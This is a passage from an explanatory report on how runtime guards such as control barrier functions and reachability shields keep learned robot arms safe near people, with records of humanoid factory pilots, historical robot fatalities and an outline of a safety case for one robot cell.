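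The policy can use only the part of the workspace that engineers can prove is safe. If they can prove only half of the arm's real braking strength, the stopping distance they must assume at 1 m/s doubles to 0.30 m, and the policy loses space it could have used safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the safe region by choosing among several trusted controllers as conditions change. Their guard kept a mobile robot's learned controller safe even when they deliberately introduced faults. However, the robot only had to follow a path, which is much simpler than assembling parts.

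In the traditional arrangement, once the trusted backup controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. On a production line, a single intervention would then stop the work until somebody restarted the robot. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the learned controller and to retrain it after a mistake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. Instead, a program checks the backup's behaviour during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network.

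Braking is a better backup for a robot arm than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. But a stopped arm can still injure someone if it has trapped their hand and keeps pressing.

### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function intervenes more gradually than Simplex, which overrides the policy completely, but only at the last moment. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents an early version intended for cars.

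Suppose the arm has to stay at least 0.5 m from a person. The engineer first defines a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe. Here the function is

$$h(x) = d - 0.5$$

where $d$ is the distance to the person in metres. The guard then requires that

$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \geq 0$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it gets close to zero.

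If the person is standing still 0.8 m away, $h$ is 0.3. An arm approaching at speed $v$ shortens the distance at that speed, so $\dot{h} = -v$. With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second, the condition becomes

$$-v + 2 \times 0.3 \geq 0$$

and the arm can approach at no more than 0.6 m/s. At a distance of 0.6 m the cap falls to 0.2 m/s, and at 0.5 m it reaches zero. More generally, the condition keeps $h$ at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ after a time $t$. That value never becomes negative, so an arm that starts in the safe region stays there.

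Finally, the guard replaces the policy's command $u_\pi$ with the nearest command $u$ that meets the condition:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) + \alpha h(x) \geq 0$$

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve at every control step. If the policy commands an approach speed of 0.4 m/s, the guard changes nothing. If it outputs 1 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s to the side, the guard reduces the approach speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. This slows the arm and also turns it about 10 degrees off its intended path.

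The problem is much harder when people move. If the person in the example walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to back away at 1 m/s to meet the condition. If there is a wall behind the arm, or its motors are too weak, no command can meet the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for finding in advance where such conflicts arise. But these results are for linear systems, and the motion of a jointed arm is not linear, so an engineer still has to decide what the robot does when the program has no solution.

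The example also assumes that the arm reaches a commanded speed immediately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that if the policy commands an acceleration instead, the command has no direct effect on $\dot{h}$, so the condition can't limit the command. One remedy is to apply the same kind of condition to $\dot{h} + \alpha h$ as well. An arm approaching at 0.6 m/s in the example would then have to brake at 1.2 m/s² or more.

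Engineers can also lose the guarantee when they approximate the calculation to make it faster. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard for industrial systems, along with a faster, trained approximation for computers that have little time for the calculation. The researchers state that the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

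### Reachability shields: always keeping a stop available

A reachability shield checks before every step that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one called SARA shield for robot arms. On their robot, it repeated the following check about 167 times a second:

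1. It plans one short step of the intended movement, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. It calculates all the space that each part of the person's body could reach before the arm has stopped, assuming that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. It does the same for the arm.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step. It also takes the step if any possible contact would be gentle enough.
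4. If the check fails, the arm carries out the stop from the last plan that passed.

An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a checked stop available. Exact calculations of this kind quickly become impossible, because the positions and speeds of six joints are 12 numbers, and trying just ten values of each would give a trillion combinations. SARA shield avoids this by enclosing the arm and the person's body in simple capsules that are slightly too large. This may stop the arm unnecessarily, but it errs on the side of safety.

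How gentle contact must be depends on whether the arm could trap the person. For a trapped hand, the shield allows 0.49 joules of kinetic energy with a blunt surface but only 0.02 with an edge. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, these limits correspond to about 0.31 and 0.06 m/s. If the hand can move away, the limit for an edge rises to 0.375 joules, or about 0.27 m/s for the same arm. To rule out trapping, the shield checks whether the hand could reach a table or another fixed surface, whether the gap could become narrower than the hand, and whether the arm is moving towards the surface. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an older version that slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact.

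Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as driving screws and joining two robot modules, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along a fixed path under different safety rules. With SARA shield and a blunt gripper, it covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered without a guard. With a shield that allowed no contact, it covered 59.2%, and with a fixed stopping zone of 1.17 m around its base, only 6.8%. Results were similar when a person worked next to the real arm, which covered 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% with the no-contact shield.

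The researchers also drove the real arm into a force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four gripper shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the shield controls the force of the first impact. However, they entered the person's position by hand, so these tests don't show what happens if the tracking system loses someone. The limits for sharp shapes are also uncertain, because they are based on the assumption that human skin resists cuts the way an animal's dewclaws do.

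### What a guard does to the success rate

The arm in those experiments followed a fixed path, so slowing it down didn't disrupt its movement. A learned policy may respond badly when a guard moves the arm to a position that wasn't in the demonstrations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on policies that generate movements from noise, as FLUX-mimic does. They simulated 100 attempts at each of three handling tasks while a ball moved across the table.

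| Guard | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |
| Path-keeping shield, no contact allowed | 69% |
| Path-keeping shield, gentle contact allowed | 72% |

The control barrier function pushed the arm off its path, and the policy rarely recovered. The path-keeping shield only slows or stops the arm along the path set by the policy. In the example with the person 0.8 m away, it would reduce both speeds in the same proportion, to 0.6 m/s forwards and 0.18 m/s sideways. Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing the arm would not give the policy inputs unlike those it was trained on.

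Even so, the shielded policy scored about 20 percentage points lower than the unguarded one. Another unsafe configuration, which Römer and colleagues label "off", scored 70%. If "off" means the same motion planner with the safety checks disabled, the planner causes most of the loss and the braking causes very little.

The team also tested the shield on a real robot that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. They report 37% better success than with guards that push the arm aside. These tests are demanding, but none involved a tight insertion. Several of the same researchers also developed SARA shield, so a trial by another laboratory would be valuable.

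Römer and colleagues class all three guards as safe, even though their success rates range from 4% to 72%. A low success rate is therefore not evidence that a guard fails to protect people. The unguarded policy had the highest success rate but no safety guarantee.

Developers can also train a policy to need fewer interventions. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), policies moved more smoothly and triggered the shield less often when they had learned to avoid the space a person could reach. The researchers ran them on a real arm but used recorded human movements, so nobody was at risk.

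### Safer learning for contact tasks

Safeguards that keep a robot at a distance from objects help little during insertion, because the robot has to touch the parts. In their review *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that insertion and assembly were the most commonly studied of these tasks. Many of the methods they reviewed try to make the learning itself safer.

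Constrained reinforcement learning gives the policy a reward $r$ to maximise and a separate cost $c$ to keep low. The cost might be 1 whenever the force exceeds a limit, and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \leq C$$

where $C$ is the permitted average cost per attempt. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight. The weight grows while the average cost is too high and shrinks when it is below the limit.

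The constraint applies to an average, so if $C$ is 0.01 and the robot makes one attempt a minute, it can exceed the force limit about five times in an eight-hour shift and still meet the constraint. With this cost, a force just above the limit also counts the same as one ten times as high. Zhang and colleagues add that such guarantees are fragile when conditions differ from those in training.

An explicit force limit is stricter, but it has to act before contact. Suppose a guard uses $h = 30 - F$, where $F$ is the contact force in newtons. In free air the force is zero and doesn't change, so the barrier condition permits any speed. An impact may then be over before the guard can respond, as with SHaRe-RL's force limit, so a force limit also needs a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a single smooth barrier function often fails when the robot goes from moving freely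 to touching something, or from sticking to sliding.

In residual learning, the policy only adds a correction to a conventional controller's command:

$$u = u_{\text{controller}} + u_{\text{learned}}$$

If the correction can shift the target by no more than 2 mm and the arm's stiffness is fixed at 1 newton per millimetre, the correction adds at most 2 newtons to a steady push. But the policy of Abuibaid and colleagues also sets the stiffness, and at 10 newtons per millimetre the same shift adds 20 newtons. They say their design promotes safety, but they give no proof and don't report how often the simulated robot exceeded a force limit.

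The table shows what each method can establish if its assumptions hold.

| Method | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Simplex with a proved backup | The robot stays in the safe region |
| Control barrier function | The robot stays in the safe region, as long as a permitted command exists |
| Reachability shield | A checked stop is available at every step |
| Lyapunov method | The arm settles, though the force may exceed its limit on the way |
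| Constrained reinforcement learning | The average or probability of violations is low |
| Residual learning | Nothing by itself; a bound on the correction can support a proof |

A Lyapunov method keeps the arm stable by proving that an energy-like quantity never increases. Zhang and colleagues also rate reachability shields highly for the strength of their guarantee. Two of the researchers assigned these ratings by judgement because no common test compares the methods on the same contact task.

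Written instructions are weaker still. A developer can tell a vision-language-action model to keep the force on a cable below 5 newtons, but Zhang and colleagues know of no published study showing that such an instruction alone reduces excessive forces on a real robot. In the systems they reviewed, a compliant controller or a guard underneath the model limits the force.

They recommend reporting successes and violations together. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 trials and exceeds a force limit in 20, it has completed the job safely in 70 to 80 of them. The two totals can't narrow that range, so a buyer should ask for the number of safe successes.

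### When the assumptions fail

Every proof in this field rests on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, including that the guard's model of the robot is correct. Thumm and colleagues assume that the arm follows its planned path within a known error and that the model includes every surface against which the arm could trap someone. If a technician moves a trolley next to the bench and the model omits it, the guard may treat a hand trapped against the trolley as free to move. If the model includes the gripper but not a long bracket held in it, the bracket can reach a person the guard calculates to be out of reach.

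The guard also needs measurements of where people are. It can allow for known errors and delays in them by enlarging the space that a person might occupy. If a measurement is 0.1 seconds old, someone walking at 1.6 m/s may have moved 16 cm. With a further position error of 5 cm, a person measured at 0.8 m may really be 0.59 m away. Even if that person has now stopped, the barrier function in the example should permit only 0.18 m/s, but without the allowance it would permit 0.6 m/s.

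If the sensors miss a person entirely, the shield has no position around which to add a margin for error. It would then let the arm move at full speed, and the proof would not apply. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. Detecting people is harder in a factory, where racks may hide them.

The time the guard takes to calculate also matters. SARA shield's calculation took 0.41 milliseconds on average, well within its control cycle of 6 milliseconds. But a guarantee depends on the longest time the calculation can take, so a factory would need a computer that finishes every calculation in time, or one that stops the arm if a calculation runs late.

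Some assumptions are about the people near the robot. SARA shield's proof doesn't cover someone who moves into the arm hard enough to get hurt, or whose hand reaches out faster than 1.6 m/s. It assumes body measurements that 95% of people don't exceed, so someone has to tell the system if a larger person works beside the robot. The proof covers only the first impact. To limit the pressure afterwards, Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor that stops the arm within 0.1 seconds.

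The guards are still useful despite these gaps, because engineers can inspect a guard's assumptions and test each one, which they can't do with the millions of numbers inside a policy. The case for a guard is strongest in a fixed cell with known equipment and reliable sensors, and much weaker where the robot handles unfamiliar parts and people may be hidden from view.

### Falling parts and badly fitted brakes

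Like PARU, a guard on distance and force doesn't protect against falling parts or faulty products. The robot could drop a heavy part on someone's foot, or fit a car's brake loosely, without the guard detecting a violation.

Defenders of guards can reply that such hazards need their own checks. For falling parts, a factory could monitor the grip, keep people out of the space below the arm's path or install a tray. It would also have to check that the guard's braking doesn't shake the part loose. Stopping a 2 kg control unit at 3.3 m/s² puts about 7 newtons on the grip, in addition to the unit's weight of about 20 newtons.

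The reply is sound, but it means a proof about distance and force can't support a general claim that the robot is safe. Someone still has to identify the other hazards and find a way to control each one.

For the brake, the factory needs an inspection that doesn't rely on the policy, such as measuring how tight each bolt is. If the robot fits one brake in 100 badly and the inspection misses one bad brake in 100, one brake in 10,000 leaves the line badly fitted. At one brake a minute, day and night, that is about one a week. Here the robot's success rate does affect people's safety, because halving the number of badly fitted brakes would also halve the number that reach the road.

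## Factory records: deployments and accidents

The failure rates in the brake example are invented for illustration. Real rates would have to come from factories, where a robot can work for thousands of hours instead of a few dozen trials. Several companies now use robots that learn in car plants and warehouses. Some publish the hours worked and the parts moved, but they publish almost nothing about how often people have to step in. Most of the evidence on fatal robot accidents comes from older machines that repeated programmed motions.

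Company announcements often blur the difference between handling and assembly, and between a pilot and regular production. Carrying a bin or laying a panel in a fixture is handling, even on an assembly line. A pilot is a trial inside a working plant, so a robot in a pilot can work on cars that customers will drive. In regular production, the plant relies on the robot for its output. In a February 2026 statement, BMW Group describes four stages for new robots: an assessment on paper, laboratory tests with tasks from BMW's plants, a first test deployment, and then the pilot.

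### Figure 02 at BMW Spartanburg

The most detailed record comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a humanoid robot called Figure 02 worked in 2025. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the deployment's length as 11 months, while BMW Group gives it as ten. Both companies report that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for about 1,250 hours, moved more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW describes the work as a pilot, although Figure AI calls it a full deployment.

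The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. This task was handling, and its tolerance was loose by the standards of assembly. The parts had to land within 5 mm, whereas the 20 mm peg in the earlier example can be only 0.025 mm off centre. The difficulty was speed, since the robot had about two seconds to place a part, 37 seconds for the whole loading phase and 84 seconds for the full cycle.

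Figure AI set targets for these times. It also set targets for each shift that the robot would load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and that nobody would need to pause or reset it. The company doesn't report whether the robot met any of these targets, so the best-documented deployment of a learned robot in a car plant has no published success rate, intervention rate or downtime.

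The published totals allow a rough check of the cycle time. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. At 84 seconds each, those cycles would take 700 hours, but the robot ran for 1,250 hours, or about 150 seconds per cycle. The extra time may have gone into tests, waiting for the line, slow cycles or recovering from mistakes. Only slow cycles and recovery from mistakes would indicate poor performance by the robot, and the totals don't separate these from the other causes.

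The robot's 1,250 hours are also too few for ten months of full-time work, since ten-hour weekday shifts would total more than 2,000 hours over that period. They equal 125 such shifts, or about 25 working weeks, which is consistent with Figure AI's mention of six months of daily running. The robot probably spent the remaining months in testing or part-time work.

A robot could also meet one of the two targets for each shift and miss the other. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so a robot with a 99% success rate would load the fixture badly about four times a shift. Unless it could correct these mistakes itself, somebody would have to step in, and the robot would miss the target of zero interventions. The intervention rate matters more for the safety of people nearby, but it is ambiguous because Figure AI's definition counts every intervention equally, whatever the risk. A person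 who presses a pause button outside the cell takes little risk, while one who goes in to straighten a panel is close to the humanoid, the sharp sheet metal and the welding robots.

Repairs bring people close to the robot as well. The forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often. It held a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the wrist's motor controllers connect directly to the computer. Figure AI describes hardware failures as minimal but doesn't report how many there were, how long repairs took, or whether the robot ever dropped a panel because its wrist failed.

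BMW Group says the pilot confirmed that humanoid robots can do precise, repetitive work safely. The company involved its occupational safety staff early, but it does not describe the safeguards around the robot or say whether there were any injuries or near misses. Even a pilot without injuries would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule used earlier for perfect trial scores, if the robot hurt nobody in its 1,250 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 420 hours.

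BMW chose the body shop for the pilot because it was already highly automated and its workers were used to new technology. The choice was sensible, but the results may not hold in a production hall with more people and less predictable parts.

### Figure 03 moves to logistics

Boeriu (2026), in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*, reported on 26 June that BMW had deployed Figure's next robot, Figure 03, to take over parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the same event more modestly, as the first demonstration of such a workflow at the plant.

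The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in a trolley. A tugger train or transport robot then takes them to the assembly workers, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. People still fit the parts to the car, so a worker has a chance to notice if the robot puts the wrong variant in a slot. Fully automatic assembly would lack this check.

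Figure 03 has soft components intended to make it safer, but it also pulls a heavy metal cart. The robot's padding would not protect a person caught between the cart and a rack. Neither company has published hours, success rates or interventions for this job.

### Leipzig and Ghent

The work planned for a robot at BMW's plant in Leipzig is closer to assembly. The robot, AEON, from Hexagon Robotics in Zürich, has a human-like upper body on wheels. BMW Group planned to use it to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components, with test deployments in December 2025 and April 2026 and a pilot from the summer. In June, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) that the pilot had begun.

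However, Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), dated 12 June, says that AEON was starting on production tasks in the plant but that battery assembly was still in the "Innovation Garage", a separate development area. The company expected to move the battery work into the factory in a later pilot and promised to have AEON in production by the end of 2026. *BMW Aktie* (2026), an article for investors, found no confirmation from BMW that AEON had reached this goal. It also describes AEON as already working on batteries in production, which goes further than Hexagon's June account.

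Volvo is at an earlier stage with the same robot. In November 2026 it announced that AEON was learning to place components in two fixtures at its plant in Ghent, Belgium. It plans a wider pilot for the first half of 2027 and production use from the middle of that year. eWEEK's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* notes that Volvo gave no figures for completed tasks, downtime or cost. The article also reports that Volvo says AEON can carry 10 kg, while Hexagon specifies 15 kg for short periods and 8 kg continuously. A load that the robot can lift once may be too heavy to hold safely all day, so the continuous figure is the better guide to the risk of dropped parts.

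A robot on wheels also brings its whole body towards people, which an arm bolted to the floor can't do. AEON weighs 60 kg and can travel at 2.4 metres per second, according to Fakti.bg's *Volvo is training humanoid robots at its plant in Belgium*. At that speed its kinetic energy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 60 \times 2.4^2 \approx 170\ \text{joules}$$

Thumm and colleagues' shield for robot arms allowed only 0.49 joules where a blunt surface could trap a hand. If AEON's full weight were behind the contact, it would have to move at no more than 0.13 metres per second to stay within that limit. In practice it would need to stop before contact or keep its body away from places where it could trap someone. Volvo expects AEON to work alongside employees, so detecting them reliably matters more than placing parts well.

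### Robots in training, behind barriers and on the night shift

In 2026, People's Daily Online reported that 11 of UBTech's Walker S1 humanoids were practising in a 200-square-metre area set aside by the car maker Dongfeng Liuzhou in southern China. They moved bins, sorted parts and collected empty containers, and were due to join the regular production lines later. A separate training centre in the city had 120 humanoids, one of which was practising how to pick up a tiny screw with two fingers. Assembly requires this skill, but it is still far from driving a screw into a car. The article doesn't include success rates for either site.

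The American company Agility Robotics has by far the largest published total of working hours. Its humanoids work at nine customer sites, including ones run by Schaeffler, GXO Logistics and Toyota's Canadian subsidiary, and have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Their work, too, is handling. The previous model, Digit 4, is known for stacking plastic bins. Its successor, Digit 5, which Agility presented on 15 September 2026, is meant for loading machines, sorting, sequencing and inspecting.

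Agility has not published a claim that those 65,000 hours passed without an injury. If they did, the same rule would put the true injury rate below about one in 22,000 hours, or one in 11 years of full-time work. The earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, whereas Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without them. The hours are good evidence that the earlier robots could keep working, but they show very little about what happens when somebody stands next to a robot.

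Digit 5 uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and can then stop or sit down. Its protection of people may therefore depend partly on machine learning, which raises the problems with learned person detectors described earlier. Sitting is sensible for a robot on two legs, because it has to keep balancing and may fall on someone if its power is cut. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stay where it is when its brakes close. Claims Journal notes that legged robots are less predictable near people than wheeled ones. The new model can also carry up to 50 pounds (23 kg), up from 35 pounds (16 kg), so it can drop heavier loads. Agility has not published a miss rate for the detection system or an intervention rate for the robot.

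Reimagine Robotics, a company founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team, has robots in two smaller businesses. At a plastics manufacturer, they tend 3D printers overnight, removing print beds, working latches and pressing controls. At a recycling operation, three robots take apart used hard drives alongside human workers. The recycling deployment is the most relevant to tight fits, because disassembly involves many of the same contact problems as assembly, including jamming. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes both deployments, but its account comes from the company's own media release and contains no performance figures.

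Reimagine's selling point is that workers can show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot. This should make the robot more useful to small firms without programmers. But teaching a robot this way, like human-guided practice in the laboratory, puts a person close to it just after its behaviour has changed.

| Robot and place | Work | Stage | Published hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | Pilot, completed | About 1,250 |
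| Figure 03, BMW Spartanburg | Sorting parts into a trolley | First demonstration | None |
| AEON, BMW Leipzig | Production tasks; battery assembly in preparation | Pilot | None |
| AEON, Volvo Ghent | Placing parts in two fixtures | Training | None |
| Walker S1, Dongfeng Liuzhou | Moving bins, sorting parts | Training | None |
| Digit, nine customer sites | Mostly stacking and moving bins | In use by customers | More than 65,000 |
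| Reimagine's robots, two businesses | Tending 3D printers, taking apart hard drives | In use by customers | None |

None of these companies has published an intervention rate or downtime for the robots in the table, and none of the robots is known to be fitting parts together in regular production. The closest example to real assembly is still the laboratory study by Mimic Robotics and BMW. Even there, each failed attempt at the cable could require an operator to step in, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026).

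### How robots have killed people

Several of the best-known victims of robot accidents were intervening in an automated process at the time. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan had a fault, and the company asked Robert Williams, 25, to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running struck him from behind and killed him. His colleagues found his body half an hour later. The manufacturer eventually paid damages to his estate in a settlement (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Cutting the vehicles' power before he climbed in would have prevented the accident.

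Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to repair a robot arm. Opening the safety fence around the arm would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence, so the power stayed on. He accidentally set the arm in motion, and it crushed him. Investigators found that his colleagues didn't know the controls and didn't realise that they could stop the robot by opening the fence.

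The 1984 accident that OSHA describes, in which a robot pinned a worker against a steel pole, followed a similar pattern. The man operated a die-casting machine and had received a week of robotics training three weeks before. Posch reports that he crossed the safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing the gate, which had an interlock that stops the machine when someone opens it. He apparently thought the space behind the robot was safe, but the robot's back end crushed him.

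Larry Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots through a keyword search of a national register of fatal work injuries. About four in five involved a robot fixed in one place, and about the same share occurred when a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of these workers were doing maintenance on the robot.

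In November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets in South Korea killed a man who was checking its sensor. The arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The death attracted attention because the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box, according to the Yonhap news agency. This was an early suspicion rather than an official finding, and it didn't establish whether a learned program was responsible. The more basic problem was that the robot could move while someone was working on it. Better recognition might have saved him, but disconnecting the power would have done so regardless of what the program recognised.

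In the cases of Williams, Urada and the die-casting operator, the robot's normal work had stopped, broken down or produced waste that someone had to clear. A success rate is therefore somewhat relevant to this kind of accident, as in the earlier production-line example. But the danger of each visit to the robot depends on whether the power is off, which no success rate measures.

### Learned robots in 2025 and 2026

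The public accounts of the deployments described here contain no reports of injuries caused by a learned controller in 2025 or 2026. They also contain no injury counts and no statements that nobody was hurt. The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence of safety, because companies seldom include accidents in product announcements.

The most specific claim about a dangerous malfunction comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

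Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel also claims the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioned and cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep into a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and he says the company "gutted" the plan in the month it closed an investment round. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance, calls his allegations false and intends to disprove them in court. No judgment or settlement appears to have been made public since, so both accounts remain untested.

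Even if the gash is real, an engineer could tell little about the danger to people from its depth without knowing the force, the speed, the shape of whatever struck the door and the cause of the malfunction. Neither Thubron nor Bloomberg Law connects the incident with the BMW plant. The court may never rule on how safe the robots are, since the case is about why Gruendel lost his job. The case could still be informative if the parties have to disclose internal test results, because Figure AI has published no test results on contact with people.

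Gruendel's claim about strength is at least relevant to safety, because it concerns how badly the robot could injure a person in a malfunction. The number of correctly loaded panels doesn't measure that.

### Why these records don't give a risk

The risk of working near robots is the number of accidents divided by the hours people spend exposed to them. The 41 deaths Layne counted over 26 years come to about 1.6 a year. If 50,000 American workers each spent 200 hours a year within reach of a robot, there would be one death in about 6 million hours of exposure. With ten times as many workers, there would be one in about 63 million. Nobody has counted these hours, so the deaths alone can't show whether working near a robot is more dangerous than working near a press or a forklift.

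The companies' operating hours can't fill this gap because they measure how long robots run, not how long people are near them. A robot that tends printers all night in an empty building adds many operating hours without putting anyone at risk, while one hour in a busy assembly hall may expose ten people.

The accident count is also incomplete. American employers have to report every work-related death to OSHA, but not near misses, and minor injuries may go unrecorded. A keyword search also misses accidents whose descriptions don't contain the right words. An entry about a death like Williams's could describe the machine as a transfer vehicle or a storage system and never use the word "robot". Layne's figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

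Deployment records have the opposite bias. Companies decide which pilots to announce and which numbers to include, and a pilot that went badly may disappear from the news. Agility recently listed on Nasdaq and Reimagine plans to raise more money, so both have a commercial reason to present their robots favourably. The figures may still be accurate. BMW's figures for Spartanburg match most of Figure AI's, which is somewhat reassuring, although the two companies are partners and may have used the same log.

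It is also hard to apply the old accidents to learned robots. They are probably a good guide to accidents during maintenance, since people will still have to clear scrap and repair wrists, and Urada would have been in the same danger whether an engineer had programmed the arm or a network controlled it. They are probably a poor guide to accidents during normal work beside an unfenced robot. A programmed robot usually repeats its path, so an experienced worker can learn where it goes, but a learned robot may still surprise a worker who has watched it complete a thousand cycles. Companies also want to remove the barriers that kept people out, which would expose workers who never had any reason to enter the cell.

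Factories could easily keep better records. For each version of the policy, they could log how often people entered the robot's working area, whether the power was off each time, how many emergency stops and dropped parts there were, and how many hours people spent within reach. In a plant with 430 cycles per shift and 250 shifts a year, a success rate of 99% means about 1,075 failures a year. If each failure brings one person into the cell, and people forget to cut the power once in 100 visits, someone will stand next to a live robot about 11 times a year. At a success rate of 99.9%, this would happen about once a year. A gate that cuts the power whenever it opens would prevent most of these cases, but not those where someone climbs over the fence.

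## Safety cases: arguing from evidence that a robot is safe enough

No factory has published records of how often learned robots injure people, so a company that wants to install one has to argue from indirect evidence, such as stopping times, contact measurements and trials. Engineers call the written argument a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A case for one robot cell therefore doesn't cover the same robot in another building.

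A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm stops before anyone can reach it". The evidence might be a measurement, a calculation or a maintenance record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and under which assumptions. Without an argument, someone reading 500 test reports has to guess what the tests are meant to prove. Many safety engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, splitting each claim into smaller ones until one piece of evidence can support each branch.

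### A short case for the control-unit cell

Suppose the cell that mounts control units on brackets has no fence. A safety laser scanner stops the arm when anyone comes within 1.04 m of its reach, the distance calculated earlier for an arm moving at 1 m/s. Only a key switch outside the scanned area can restart the arm. A tray catches dropped units, and a gauge checks whether each mounted unit is properly seated. The safety case's main claim is that the cell is safe enough for trained adult workers in this hall.

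| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits or traps someone | The arm stops before anyone can reach it | Scanner data, measured stopping time, distance calculation | Someone leans over the scanned area |
| The arm restarts while someone is clearing a failure | The arm stays still until the person has left | Circuit diagram, tests of the key switch | A colleague turns the key without looking |
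| The robot drops or throws a unit | The unit lands in the tray | Drop tests | A unit released at full speed |
| A loose unit leaves the cell | The gauge rejects it | Tests with deliberately misfitted units | A kind of misfit that nobody tested |

The first claim holds only if the scanner detects a leg at the edge of its area, the arm reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes within another 0.3, and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. Engineers can measure all of these except how fast people will approach. If someone runs at 3 m/s, the distance needed grows to 1.6 m. The third claim also has a limit that simple drop tests would not show, because a unit released 1 m above the tray while the arm is moving at 1 m/s lands about 0.45 m further along.

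The first claim does not depend on FLUX-mimic's 85% success rate. The rate matters more for the second claim, because at one unit a minute, the 15% of attempts that fail might require people to enter the cell 72 times in an eight-hour shift and rely on the restart lock each time.

The case also needs an argument that the list of hazards is complete, which is probably the hardest claim to support. Engineers often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a group goes through each function and asks what would happen if it happened too early, too late, too strongly or not at all. For example, the unit falls if the gripper releases it too early, and the arm may pull the bracket off the jig if the gripper releases too late. The method makes omissions less likely but can't rule them out.

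### How reliable a safety function has to be

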